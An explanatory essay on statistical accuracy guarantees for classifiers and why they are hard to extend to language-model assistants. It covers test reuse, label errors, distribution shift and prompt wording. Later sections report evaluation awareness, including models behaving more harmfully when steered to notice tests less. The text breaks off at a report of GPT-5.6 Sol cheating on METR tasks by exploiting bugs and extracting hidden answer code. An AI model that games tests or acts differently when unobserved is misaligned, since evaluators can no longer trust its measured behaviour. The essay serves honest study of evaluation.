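IDx could not adjust its software to the trial's patients, but most developers have no outside company restricting their access to the test data. They usually test many versions of a network on the same published set of labelled examples.

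Suppose a team has fifty postcode readers, all finished before anyone looks at the test digits, and reports the one with the fewest errors. The tester can correct for this choice in the same way as for a bound from training data, by giving each of the k networks an equal share, α/k, of the allowed failure probability. This is called the union bound, and it works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. Hoeffding's margin is then

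√(ln(k/α)/(2n))

The exact bound works the same way, with α/k in place of α. If the best of the fifty readers misread 60 of 2,007 digits, this substitution reduces the lower bound on its accuracy from 96.3% to 95.6%. The reduction is small because k appears inside a logarithm. Even with a million networks, the margin for 10,000 digits is only 2.9 percentage points.

This calculation requires a complete list of networks before the test begins. In practice, developers test a network, look at the score, change something and test again. The later networks depend on the test data through the scores, so the list has to include every network that the team might have built if the scores had come out differently. Suppose that each test tells the team only whether the new version beat the old one. After k such answers there are 2ᵏ possible histories, each of which could have led to a different final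 network. The union bound must cover all of them, and k comes out of the logarithm:

√((k × ln 2 + ln(1/α))/(2n))

With 10,000 test items and 95% confidence, the two margins compare as follows.

| k | k networks fixed in advance | Final network built after k yes/no answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 1.9 points | 6.0 points |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 18.7 points |

A team with no knowledge of the task could exploit repeated access to test scores. On a test of 10,000 yes/no questions, for example, the team could submit 1,000 files of random guesses and see how each one scored. It could then keep the files that scored above 50%, reverse every answer in the rest, and take a majority vote of all 1,000 files on each question. The vote would get about 60% of the test questions right, but only about half of any new questions.

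*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to reuse a test set, or holdout set, safely. Developers never see the test data. They submit each network to an algorithm, which compares its accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the test set. If the two are close, the algorithm returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing new about the test items. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test figure with random noise added. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that barely depend on any one person's record. Here it prevents developers from learning enough about individual test items to tune a network to them.

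Each answer that exposes a gap between the two sets uses up some of the protection. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of failed hypotheses that the reusable holdout can handle grows with the square of the size of the test set. Dwork and colleagues also give a guarantee based on how briefly one can describe what the developers learned, which is the idea behind counting 2ᵏ histories.

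Most test sets have had no such protection, yet models seem to have overfitted to them less than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied more than one hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate model. During a competition, teams repeatedly test their models on one set of data and see their scores on a public ranking. The final ranking uses a separate set that nobody has tested on before. If teams had tuned their models to the first set, their scores would have dropped on the final one, but the study found "little evidence of substantial overfitting".

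One explanation is that the models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) found that models built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, agree in their predictions much more than one might expect. The union bound counts each new network as another chance to score well by luck, but a network that gives nearly the same answers as the last one adds little to that chance. The paper proves that this similarity reduces the damage from reusing the test set.

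These findings are reassuring about ordinary practice, but they don't make the guarantee valid for a reused test set. Kaggle teams have a reason not to tune too closely to the public set, because unseen data will decide the final ranking. A company that wants a good score on a published test set may have no such reason. A tester who needs a valid bound still has to use fresh data or account for earlier uses of the test set.

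### Wrong labels

Everything so far assumes that the clerk's labels are correct. Let e be the share of the population that would receive a wrong label. A classifier's true accuracy and its agreement with the labels can differ only because of those items, so they differ by at most e.

Northcutt and colleagues (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated the share of wrong labels in ten widely used test sets, mostly of images. They used confident learning, which flags items where a trained network strongly predicts a label other than the recorded one, allowing for how confident it usually is about each class. People then checked the flagged items. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The true figure may be higher, since the count omits wrong labels that the method did not flag.

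If 3.3% of labels were wrong in the sorting office's test, a perfect postcode reader would score only 96.7%. A reader that agreed with 9,700 of 10,000 labels would have a lower bound of 96.7% on its agreement with the labels, but only 93.4% on its true accuracy. A larger test would measure agreement with the labels more precisely, but it would not narrow this gap, because e, the share of wrong labels, would stay the same.

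For a good network, agreement with the labels usually understates accuracy, since the network is often right where the label is wrong. Agreement can overstate accuracy if the training labels contain the same mistakes as the test labels. For example, if the clerks who labeled both sets read a certain style of 1 as a 7, the network will learn to make that error too, and the test will count it as correct.

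Wrong labels did less harm to comparisons between models. When Northcutt and colleagues removed or corrected them, the models' rankings on the benchmarks stayed the same. Such rankings help in choosing a network, but a guarantee needs the network's actual accuracy. To bound it, a tester can have experts recheck a random sample of the labels. If they find no mistakes in 300, the rule of three puts the label error rate e below 1% with 95% confidence. By the union bound, this limit and the 95% bound on agreement hold together with at least 90% confidence.

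Experts can work from incomplete information. In the IDx-DR trial, scans that measure the thickness of the retina revealed swelling at its center in 19 of the fully analyzed patients, but the reading center, using photographs, had found it in only six of them. When Abràmoff and colleagues added the scans to the definition of the disease, the classifier's sensitivity fell from 87.2% to 85.9%.

### When the population changes

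Distribution shift, a difference between the inputs tested and the inputs the classifier receives in use, can invalidate the guarantee even when the labels are perfect and nobody has reused the test set. The best-known measurement of how small a shift is enough comes from ImageNet, whose standard version contains internet photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Researchers had tested networks on the same images for years.

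For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected photographs from Flickr, one of the original sources, and asked paid online workers which ones showed a given object. They kept 10,000 pictures that workers had selected about as often as they selected pictures from the old test set. Published networks were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures.

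The networks kept almost the same order on the new test set, and those with the highest scores on the old one tended to lose the least. If years of reuse had caused the drop by tuning networks to the old test set, the highest scorers should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. They also built a version from the pictures that workers had selected most often, and the networks scored about two points higher on it than on the old test set, so a small change in how people chose the pictures had moved accuracy by about 14 points.

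Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues explained much of the drop in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). Only a few workers had judged each picture, so some unclear pictures got high scores by luck. The new pool contained more unclear pictures, so matching the scores still let in harder pictures than the original set had. Correcting for this explained all but about 3.6 of the 11.7 points that networks had lost on average. The correction makes the networks look better, but it also means that a careful team tried to reproduce a population and got a measurably different one.

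A simple inequality limits how much accuracy can change. For a fixed classifier and two populations P and Q,

|accuracy on P − accuracy on Q| ≤ TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance. If P(x, y) is the share of population P that consists of input x with correct label y, then

TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(x, y) − Q(x, y)|

where the sum covers every possible pair of input and label. The distance is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with nothing in common. It also equals the largest difference between the shares that P and Q give to any set of pairs. Accuracy is the share of one particular set, the pairs that the classifier gets right, so it can't change by more than this distance.

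Suppose that sevens with a bar through the stem rise from 2% to 7% of the digits on the mail, and the other digits keep the same proportions among themselves. The distance is 0.05, so a guarantee of 96.7% accuracy on the old mail becomes 91.7% on the new mail, at the same confidence level. The actual loss of accuracy can be almost 5 percentage points. If the network misreads every barred seven and 1% of the other digits, its accuracy falls from 97.0% to 92.1%.

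The inequality is hard to use because the distance usually can't be measured. Two samples of photographs will almost never share a picture, even if they come from the same population, so comparing them gives no information about the distance. The distance can also be very large when accuracy barely changes. If a new camera adds a faint mark to every picture, the old and new populations have no picture in common and the distance is 1, although the mark may have little effect on accuracy. The inequality is more useful for working out a minimum distance from a measured drop in accuracy. The ImageNet networks lost at least 11 percentage points, so the distance between the populations behind the two test sets must have been at least about 0.11, apart from sampling error.

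If the tester knows how the population has changed, reweighting can correct the estimate without new labels. The tester gives each test item the weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), the input's probability in the new population divided by its probability in the old one. The weighted share of correct answers in the old sample then estimates accuracy on the new population.

In the IDx-DR trial, the classifier flagged 37 of the 38 patients with vision-threatening disease (97.4%) and 136 of the 160 with milder disease (85.0%). The severe cases made up 19% of all cases in the trial. In a clinic where they made up half, the expected sensitivity would be the average of the two rates, about 91%. But this estimate depends much more on the 38 severe cases than the trial's own estimate did, so it would have a wider margin of error.

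Reweighting works under three conditions. First, the correct label for a given input must be the same in both populations. A change in the medical definition of the disease would break this condition, because the same photograph would then need a different label. Second, the tester must know the weights or be able to estimate them well. Third, the old sample must have had some chance of including every kind of input in the new population. The trial enrolled nobody under 22, so no reweighting of its results can give the sensitivity for the children in the Karlsburg hospital.

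A change in the disease's prevalence causes less trouble. If people with the disease look the same in both populations, and so do people without it, sensitivity and specificity stay the same and the tester can recalculate everything else. With the trial's figures, about three quarters of flagged patients have the disease if a quarter of all patients do, but only about a third have it if one patient in twenty does.

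*Implementing and evaluating a fully functional AI-enabled model* reports that EyeArt, another retinopathy classifier, had a sensitivity close to 96% in both an American study of 893 patients and an English study of more than 30,000. But its specificity was 85.3% in the American study and only 54.0% in the English one. A different rate of disease alone would not change specificity, so the patients, the photographs or the definition of a positive case must also have differed. The tester could only discover this by labelling a sample of English images.

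### New samples from a system in use

Once a classifier is in use, its records can provide a sampling frame. Google and its partners have done this in southern India, where their retinopathy classifier has screened more than 600,000 people. About once a quarter, they drew a random sample of images from the system's records and sent them to eye specialists for grading. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 4,537 patients at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. For severe disease, sensitivity was 97.0% (95% interval 92.6% to 99.2%) and specificity was 96.4%.

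Several of the researchers work for Google, and some of their choices favor the classifier. They included only images that all three graders agreed on, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. The accuracy figures also leave out ungradable images. The classifier rejected 20.9% of images, while the specialists found 13.1% ungradable. Patients over 60 were more than twice as likely as younger ones to have an image that the classifier rejected.

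Brant and colleagues also report that the system missed none of the 146 patients with severe disease, because it referred even those it had graded as moderate. By the rule of three, zero misses in 146 patients is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2%.

Regular sampling can detect changes in the patients, the cameras or the software, and Brant and colleagues recommend it for all such systems. They note that even an update meant to improve a model can make it worse. But changes take longer to detect when the disease is rare. The 146 severe cases came from four and a half years of sampling, or about eight per quarter. If the classifier caught all eight in one quarter, the lower bound on its sensitivity for that quarter would be only 69%. Combining all the quarters gives the much narrower published interval, which describes the average over the whole period. That interval applies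 to the next quarter's patients only if the patients and the way the clinics photograph them stay much the same.

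## Language models have no known population of prompts

The Indian screening program could recheck its retinopathy classifier every quarter because its system kept a record of the images. A shop about to launch an assistant has no such record. But the most common explanation of why testing can't certify the assistant is that the number of possible prompts is unlimited. In *Why Testing AI for Safety Is Necessary — But Still Not Enough*, an opinion article for business leaders, Somani (2026) writes that any nontrivial AI system has infinitely many possible inputs, so a test suite of any size is "still a rounding error".

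### The argument from infinite inputs

The number of possible prompts is finite, because every model has a maximum prompt length, but it is too large for any test to cover a noticeable share of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

An image classifier has far more possible inputs than a chatbot with 1,000-token prompts. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Each number has 256 possible values, which gives about 10^362,500 possible pictures. A few thousand randomly drawn pictures are still enough for a useful bound on the classifier's accuracy, because the binomial formula doesn't include the number of possible inputs. The huge number of possible prompts therefore doesn't by itself rule out a similar bound for a chatbot.

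Somani also points out that small changes in input can produce very different behavior. This makes it unreliable to judge untested prompts by their similarity to tested ones, but the binomial bound doesn't depend on similarity. Even if a network's errors were scattered erratically among neighboring inputs, a random sample would still measure how often it is wrong.

He is right that a sample can't show that a failure is impossible, and that a test can easily miss a rare one. For those cases he recommends formal methods, which are used to prove that a system can't behave in certain ways within a defined boundary. But his main example of failed testing doesn't fit the argument. Robodebt, an Australian government system for recovering welfare payments, sent out false debt notices because it relied on invalid assumptions about how to average people's income over time. A random sample of notices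 would quickly reveal a flaw that affects many of them, if someone checked each one against the person's real income.

### Why there is no sampling frame

The assistant does not meet the first of the five conditions, a known population. The sorting office can sample its mail, but nobody has a comparable source of the prompts that a new language model will receive.

One reason is that nobody fixes the model's uses in advance. The company that supplies the shop's model may also supply a law firm and a school, and customers of all three can type whatever they like. Tang and Böhme (2025), in *Empirical Computation*, contrast this with ordinary programs, whose "contract" with users limits inputs to an agreed format.

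They showed how much this matters by asking GPT-3.5 Turbo, a now outdated model, to sort lists of numbers. It correctly sorted 95% of lists of 20 random numbers written in digits. With the numbers spelled out in English, it correctly sorted only a little over half of lists of 15, and in Korean it failed all 50 times. It correctly sorted 56% of lists of 50 numbers from a random number generator, but 70% when a language model had made up the list. Even though sorting has a clear scoring rule, GPT-3.5 Turbo had no single accuracy at it, because the result depended on which lists people gave it and in what form.

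The requests also change over time. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI estimates a new model's behavior by having it answer conversations that users had with an earlier model. They warn that "usage distributions are not fixed", and list new applications, world events, new tools and the seasons among the causes. A more capable model may also attract different requests. Customers will ask the shop's assistant for more gift suggestions if it makes good ones, and will phone about refunds if it handles them badly. The population of prompts therefore depends partly on the system being tested. The sorting office doesn't have this problem, because people address their letters the same way whichever network reads them.

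Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT. The rate of a typical kind varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings during that time. However, the change in users' conversations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would by itself have made the forecasts wrong by a factor of about 2.5 at most. That is a good result for a forecast, but an error of that size is a serious problem for a guarantee, because multiplying a 2% error rate by 2.5 lowers accuracy from 98% to 95%.

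A customer's message is also only part of the input. The system prompt differs between applications, so the same sentence about a broken kettle produces a different prompt in every shop. If the assistant can look up orders, the search results enter the prompt too. Williams and colleagues note that a coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls, many of which depend on files and services outside the conversation.

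Williams and colleagues made their largest forecasting error on a behavior in which GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the difference to mismatches between the test environment and the live one, rather than to a change in what users asked.

Finally, a model's replies affect its later inputs. A customer's second message usually responds to the assistant's first reply, for example by giving an order number it asked for or complaining about a refund it refused. Two assistants that serve the same customers therefore face different populations of inputs after the first message. Replaying old conversations to a new assistant tests it on messages that respond to another assistant's replies. OpenAI's method has this limitation because it generates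 only one new response per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates, but those experiments concerned rates of misbehavior in ChatGPT, not the accuracy of an assistant settling a refund over ten messages.

### How the mix of requests changes accuracy

Suppose the shop gets around these problems by running a pilot. For a month, a random group of customers uses the assistant, and experienced clerks check its replies to 10,000 randomly chosen messages. Routine requests, such as questions about delivery times, make up 95% of the messages, and the assistant handles 98% of them correctly. The other 5% are unusual requests, such as a refund to a closed bank account, and it handles 70% of those correctly. The overall accuracy is

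0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70% = 96.6%

If the messages are independent, the lower bound at 95% confidence is about 96.3%.

The shop then adds a page where customers can track their parcels. Most people with routine questions no longer need the assistant, so unusual requests rise to 40% of its messages. The accuracy is now

0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 70% = 86.8%

The assistant's accuracy has fallen by 9.8 percentage points, more than thirty times the test's margin of error, even though the assistant is the same and the clerks made no mistakes.

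A more useful report would state the accuracy on each kind of request separately. The pilot included about 9,500 routine messages and 500 unusual ones, which give lower bounds on accuracy of about 97.7% and 66%. Both bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence, so the shop could calculate that the assistant is at least about 85% accurate on the new mix. This works if the clerks can reliably tell the two kinds apart and accuracy within each kind stays the same. It is doubtful that accuracy would stay the same within a category as loose as "unusual". After a product recall, for example, many unusual messages would be about the recall, which never came up in the pilot.

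### When test prompts differ from real ones

Without some assumption relating test prompts to deployment prompts, a test gives no information about deployment. Kaur (2026) shows this for safety tests that count harmful outputs in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Let Q be the distribution of prompts in the test and P the distribution in deployment. Let h equal 1 for a prompt that leads to a harmful output and 0 otherwise. A test on prompts from Q that finds no harm puts an upper bound on the average of h under Q, which is the harm rate in the test population. A guarantee about deployment requires a bound on the average of h under P.

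The first bound doesn't imply the second. Suppose a set of prompts A is extremely rare under Q but makes up nearly all of P, and the model produces a harmful output for every prompt in A and for no others. The test will almost certainly find no harmful outputs, yet nearly every real prompt will produce one. For the shop, A might be all messages in Polish, if the testers wrote in English and the shop then opened in Poland. No number of extra test prompts from Q would help.

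The argument applies to any system, but when the test inputs come from the population itself, as at the sorting office, Q and P are the same. A tester who can't sample from the population has to assume some link between Q and P. One option is to use the total variation inequality, if the tester can justify a limit on the distance between them.

Another way to link use to the test is to assume that no prompt is more than M times as common in use (P) as in the test (Q). The failure rate in use is then at most M times the failure rate in the test. In the shop's example, unusual requests rose from 5% to 40% of messages, so M is 8 if the messages within each kind keep the same proportions. The failure rate in the pilot was 3.4%, so the limit for the new mix is 27.2%, about twice the actual 13.2%. The total variation inequality gives a weaker limit of 38.4%, because the distance between the two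 mixes is 0.35. Both calculations require the tester to know how the mix has changed, which the tester of a new product with unknown uses does not know.

Kaur then measured how much the prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, differ from real ones. AdvBench has 520 prompts and HarmBench has 400, and both contain harmful requests that a model should refuse. She compared them with 9,089 opening messages drawn at random from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. She turned each prompt into a list of numbers in two ways. One counts words and pairs of words, giving more weight to rare ones, and the other uses a small neural network that gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings.

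By the first method, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real messages. The second gave almost the same result, 0.19 and 0.055. Kaur also found that the two benchmarks are about as far from each other as from real use. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

These figures show that the populations differ, but it's harder to tell from them by how much. Prompts on a narrow range of subjects resemble each other, and a varied collection of real messages has a low similarity to almost anything. Text similarity also doesn't show whether a model fails more often on one set than the other.

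Kaur acknowledges a more important limit, which is that the real messages represent only ordinary traffic, while deployment also includes people who deliberately try to get harmful answers. AdvBench and HarmBench could be far from ordinary conversations but close to those attacks, as their designers intended. She knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show whether they are, and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the existing benchmarks. Her paper also calculates how large a clean test must be to provide evidence about rare harms, but those calculations apply only to the population the test sampled.

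Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is "very difficult" to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test.

### The effect of rewording a prompt

Even if the testers know exactly what customers will ask, they may not know how customers will phrase it, and a model's answers can depend heavily on the phrasing. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. It also describes a study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which different paraphrases could change which model performed best.

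The most detailed recent measurements come from *The Wording Effect*, an IBM study by Thakur, An and colleagues (2026). It used 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, two of mathematics and one of general knowledge. A language model rewrote each problem in about 20 ways, for instance by making it more polite, reordering the information or presenting it as a question from a chef. A second model discarded any version with a different correct answer. Eight small and medium-sized open models then answered the remaining versions.

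One of the models, Phi-4, solved 93.4% of the grade-school mathematics problems in their original wording. It answered only 38.2% of the problems correctly in every version, but 99.2% correctly in at least one. In one problem, Phi-4 correctly added up the thickness of four books, even when a rewrite described them as part of an artist's display. When another rewrite turned the problem into a series of questions, it replied that there was not enough information.

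The 38.2% figure is the share of problems that Phi-4 answered correctly in every version, which is a much harder standard than average accuracy on reworded problems. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each version correctly would get all 21 versions right for only about a third of the problems. The result therefore shows that many answers depend on the wording, but it doesn't show that average accuracy fell by 55 points.

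Studies of average accuracy find smaller changes. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that paraphrasing multiple-choice science questions lowered the accuracy of two small models by 6 to 10 percentage points. This is a net drop, since paraphrasing also corrected some wrong answers.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no detectable change in models' average preferences when prompts were reworded. Models chose which of two problems they would deal with first, one involving a living subject or one involving an object. Another model reworded the 285 prompts, and two more models approved 262 of the new versions. Four models put the living subject first about as often with either wording. The test measured a preference, not accuracy, and an average can stay the same while individual answers change in both directions.

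The size of the effect also depends on which models write, check and score the rewordings. When Thakur and colleagues used other models for these tasks, the average share of problems answered correctly in the original wording but incorrectly in at least one rewording fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. The ranking of the tested models by fragility stayed almost the same. No people checked the rewordings, so some of the measured fragility may come from rewordings that accidentally changed the problem.

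A guarantee depends on whether the customer or the developer chooses the wording. The customer's wording is part of the population, so if testers draw real messages at random, polite and rude versions appear about as often as they will in use. The binomial bound then needs no correction for the model's sensitivity to wording. If wording causes the model to fail on 3% of messages, those failures are already included in its error rate. But if testers write the questions themselves, the score measures the model's accuracy on the testers' style of writing.

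The developer's formatting is part of the system rather than the population of prompts. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the character that separates worked examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 percentage points. A shop's customers never see this character, and the shop can keep it fixed. But if the shop's software uses a different separator from the one in the test, the test measured a different system, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

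### Models that can recognize a test

Test prompts can also differ from real ones in ways the model can detect. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell a test from real use and for any statements it makes about being in a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) says it has become more common for models to make this distinction, which has made testing before release less reliable.

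Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well twelve models could tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed each model 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked several questions about where each transcript came from. They then calculated the probability that a random test transcript would get a higher "test" score than a random real one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family.

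The judging models relied partly on writing style. When Li and colleagues had models judge real conversations with various other models, every judge rated those with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The real conversations also came from public sources, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

OpenAI's study had access to real ChatGPT conversations, and the separation between these and tests was much clearer. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.38% of the real conversations as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the runs in every group of ordinary tests, including well-known programming and mathematics benchmarks. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file with a particular name. Many of its mistakes on real conversations involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

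The shares of the two populations that GPT-5.2 labeled as tests differ by at least 93 percentage points, so the total variation distance between the populations is at least 0.93, apart from sampling error. At that distance, if a model has a certified accuracy of 99% on the test, the total variation inequality guarantees only about 6% in use. The real accuracy in use may be nearly the same as in the test, but guaranteeing that would require a further assumption that the model behaves alike in both settings.

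A model that behaves well only when a prompt looks like a test would fit Kaur's argument exactly. Prompts that look like real use would be the set A, which is rare in the test but makes up nearly all of deployment. It is less certain whether current models behave this way. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to mention being in a test. In some cases, this made the model more likely to take harmful actions in scenarios designed to tempt it. Anthropic changed the model but kept the scenarios the same, so this is more direct evidence than a comparison of test scores with behavior in use.

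Other results suggest that the effect is often small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of the compliance gap, the difference in how often a model complies with requests in different settings. Only five of 25 models had a gap above 1%. The paper also cites a finding that a model's statements about being tested have a limited effect on what it does. It notes that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to tests of ability, so awareness may matter less for questions about delivery times than for attempts to obtain dangerous instructions.

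The easiest way to check whether a model is aware of being tested is to look for statements of that awareness in its answers, but this misses a lot. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models whose internal activity they could read. In every model, a simple calculation on that activity could separate test prompts from real ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign of awareness in their text. Whether an answer contained such a sign had almost no relation to the internal measurement for the same prompt.

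Developers can still use these statements as a warning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam mentioned being in a test during safety evaluations and in real use. The rates were similar except in one evaluation, which used attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The report adds that silence doesn't prove a lack of awareness. When a model makes such statements often, the test may be of little use. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model had mentioned being in a test too often.

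Building test prompts from real conversations removes most of the obvious signs of a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new responses to past ChatGPT conversations, three measures of evaluation awareness were all within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. But not every test can be built this way. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that many serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to models. A model with enough information about its situation could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, even if everything else looked realistic.

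### Sampling from a stated distribution

A guarantee is still possible, because the bound needs a distribution that the tester can sample, and anyone can specify one. The shop could choose all the messages that customers sent during its pilot, or the output of a program that combines products, problems and writing styles at random. If the test also meets the other four conditions, the bound holds for that distribution.

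This reply is correct, and OpenAI's method of sampling logged conversations relies on it. But it gives the shop a narrower guarantee. Williams and colleagues say that their forecasts are "conditional on the sampled traffic distribution", and the shop's guarantee would need the same condition. The test can support a figure of "at least 96.3% of replies to messages like those in the September pilot", if "like those" means drawn from the same distribution. Applying that figure to replies to customers in general means predicting that the distribution will stay the same.

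The shop can make that prediction safer by controlling which requests reach the assistant. For example, it could offer the assistant only for deliveries and returns and send everything else to a clerk. A new kind of request would then mean more work for the clerks instead of more errors by the assistant, as long as the software that sorts the messages recognizes it. That software can be a fixed classifier, but it needs its own test, because any request it wrongly passes to the assistant may lie outside the population that the shop's guarantee covers.

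## Deciding whether a language model's answer is correct

To apply the coin-flip argument to the shop's assistant, the tester needs a scoring rule that marks every reply as right or wrong. If the rule leaves some replies undecided, the assistant has no single error rate p for the tester to estimate from a sample.

Suppose the shop's clerks check 10,000 replies, find 9,300 right and 300 wrong, and can't agree on the other 400. The measured accuracy is between 93% and 97%, and a sample ten times as large would leave the same gap. If the shop counts every disputed reply as wrong, it still gets a valid lower bound of about 92.6% at 95% confidence. Counting them this way is a decision about what "correct" means, and the clerks have to make it before they see the results.

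### Why open answers are hard to score

A picture of a 7 has one correct label, but a question about returns can be answered correctly in many ways, such as "within 14 days" or "you have two weeks." A program that compares words would rate those two answers as different, and "you can return it" and "you can't return it" as nearly identical. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that scoring by word overlap doesn't work for open-ended questions, and that writing a rule-based program to score the answers is extremely difficult.

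A reply can also be partly right, for instance if it gives the correct refund but the wrong address for the parcel. Graders can give such replies partial credit, and Hoeffding's inequality still bounds the average score. But an average of 0.9 could mean that every reply has a small flaw or that one reply in ten is useless, and the difference would matter to customers.

Other replies are right only for some readers. One line about the fuse in the plug may be all an electrician needs, while another customer can't act on it. The clerk who grades the reply sees only the message and has to guess which kind of customer wrote it.

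Different graders therefore produce different scores. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on the decisions of European executives, used human experts as graders and warns that other experts would produce different numbers. The shop can allow for this by making the grading procedure part of the scoring rule. For example, two clerks might grade each reply against a written checklist, with a third to settle disagreements. The bound covers the average standard of the staff if the shop draws the clerks at random from its staff for each reply, but only the standard of those three clerks if the same three grade everything.

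### Denning's case against validating language models

Peter Denning, a computer scientist, argues in two columns that language models can't be validated well enough to rely on, while ordinary neural networks can. Denning describes validation as running a model many times and comparing its outputs with what happened. For example, engineers trust a standard model of computer networks because tests have shown that its predictions of throughput are accurate to within 5%. To do the same for a language model, he writes, "we would need a precise definition of LLM output for each input". The main jobs people give these models have no such definition. He lists holding conversations, summarizing texts and creating things such as essays and poems, and he attributes the difficulty to human standards for such work, not to the machine.

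His case for ordinary networks rests on the universal approximation theorem. It concerns continuous functions, for which a small enough change in the input produces only a small change in the output. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin E above zero, there is a network g such that

|f(x) − g(x)| < E for every input x in the range

Denning takes this to mean that a large enough network, trained on enough examples, will give an output within E of the correct one, even for inputs it was not trained on.

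The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. A trained network can match f on every training example and still be far from f between them, because the examples constrain the network only at those points.

An extra assumption would fill the gap, namely that neither f nor the trained network changes by more than L per unit of distance. If the network is also within e of the correct value on every training example, its error at an input a distance d from the nearest example is at most e + 2Ld. But keeping d small takes a huge number of examples. If the input consists of 20 numbers between 0 and 1, dividing each range into ten parts produces 10^20 cells to fill with examples. This kind of bound depends on the size of the input space because it covers every input, whereas a random sample bounds only the average error.

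People validate an ordinary network by comparing its outputs with recorded outcomes, as Denning recommends, and this works without the theorem. It also works for image labeling, because testing a classifier on a random sample of images bounds its average accuracy. The IDx-DR trial did this for photographs of the retina, separately for patients with and without the disease. Denning excludes image labeling because changing a few pixels can switch the label, so nothing limits the error on a new image. This is true of any single image, but it doesn't prevent a bound on the average.

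Whether a system can have a guarantee of average accuracy therefore depends more on the task than on the type of network. If the shop uses a language model only to sort messages into "delivery", "returns" and "other", and nobody changes the model, it is a fixed classifier and the clerks can score it like any other. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, warns that systems that generate text or images have no guarantee of correctness by default. But he sets aside tasks such as multiple-choice questions because they are essentially simple classification, for which statisticians already have many methods.

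Denning also objects that a language model feeds each word it produces back into its input, which can amplify errors. This may well raise the error rate, but a test that scores whole replies already counts the resulting mistakes. He reports that hallucinations (nonsense or falsehoods) occur in under 5% of responses in general use for most models and in over 70% in some narrow fields such as law. Calculating these rates requires a rule for what counts as a hallucination. In an earlier column in Communications of the ACM, he accepts that extensive testing might give a language model a "hallucination likelihood", which is close to the guarantee the sorting office has.

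His objection is strongest for open-ended answers, because the tester has to write the scoring rule and then defend both the rule and the result.

### One set of runs, three results

METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on the rule for judging answers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, reports a "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

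GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by METR's definition, which covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
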